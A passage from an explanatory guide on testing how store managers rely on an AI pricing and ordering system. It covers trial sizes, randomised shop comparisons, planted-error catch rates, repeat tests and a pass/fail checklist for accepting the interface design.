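Collecting more decisions from the same managers helps less than it seems, because one manager's decisions tend to resemble each other. If 20 managers make 50 decisions each and the correlation between a manager's decisions is 0.1, the 1,000 decisions provide only as much information as about 170 independent ones.

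A company may also want to show that a simpler screen does no harm. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because the trial may have been too small to detect one. Baer and colleagues decided in advance that two extra errors in 20 predictions would matter, and tested whether they could rule out a loss that large. When they compared highlights that were 100% and 85% accurate, they could neither detect a loss nor rule out one of that size, so they called the result inconclusive.

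### Follow business results when nobody learns the right answer

The chain can't know which markdowns were right in real shops, so for the reliance measures it can use a simulated market in which it knows how customers respond to every price. For real sales, it can randomly assign shops to the old or new interface and compare their average income. This shows which interface led to better decisions overall, though not which individual decisions were right.

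Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging reliance by outcomes, if necessary days or weeks later. They would call it overreliance when someone relies on a language model and doesn't achieve the desired result. Under that definition, a manager who accepted a recommended price would have overrelied if a warm winter then hurt sales. Comparing average results between two randomly assigned groups of shops avoids this problem because the weather affects both groups.

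But business results vary a lot. If income differs between shops by 10% for reasons unrelated to the interface, you need about 50 shops per group to detect a 5% change and about 310 to detect a 2% change, by the formula above. A chain with ten shops can't run a trial that large, so it has to rely more on rehearsals and use its sales figures to check for large problems.

### Test again after several weeks

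Managers may do well on the first day because the screen is new, or badly because it is unfamiliar. The chain could repeat the prediction test with new cases after six and twelve weeks. It could also repeat the test whenever the policy changes, because managers who learned the old version thoroughly may be the most likely to misjudge the new one.

The chain should also track how many planted errors managers catch over time. If managers predict the system better each month but catch fewer errors, their trust in it may be growing faster than their knowledge of its limits. Asking managers to price a few products without advice would show whether they are losing the skill they need to challenge the system.

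### Apply the same tests to notices

For the notice about 375 scarves, a manager could answer three questions: what happens if nobody responds by 10:00, what would make the order smaller, and what will the system do next time if the manager only cuts the quantity to 125? (It will order another 250.)

The chain can also send notices with planted errors, using orders that never reach a supplier. It should count only corrections made before the deadline. If managers fix 12 of 20 faulty orders but three of the fixes are late, the catch rate is 45%, not 60%. The chain should run the test at the normal volume of notices and also count how many correct orders managers change.

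The two reliance measures need an extra step here, because managers don't normally choose a quantity before a notice arrives. The chain could ask them to do so for a small sample of orders.

### A checklist for accepting or rejecting a design

The company should set its pass marks before it sees any results. High satisfaction or adherence should not make up for a failed test.

| Test | Accept the design if | If not |
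|---|---|---|
| Predicting the system | Most managers get at least 16 of 20 new cases right, including those that expose misreadings | Rewrite the explanation |
| Changing the advice | Most managers can name a change that works when the company tries it on the system | Check whether the explanation or the manager is wrong |
| Planted errors | Managers catch more errors than with the recommendation alone, without disputing much more good advice | Put the missing evidence on the screen |
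| Appropriate reliance | The corrections are worth more than the right answers lost, at real frequencies and costs | Reject the design, even if adherence rose |
| Randomised trial | The results rule out a loss larger than the company's limit | Reject the design if there is a clear loss. If the result is inconclusive, extend the trial or keep the simpler screen |
| Business results | Income over a full season shows no sign of a fall | Pause the rollout and look for the cause |
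| Repeat tests | Managers still pass after twelve weeks and after a policy change | Retrain them or simplify the design |
| Notices | Managers correct enough faulty orders before the deadline, at the normal volume of notices | Send fewer notices or require approval first |
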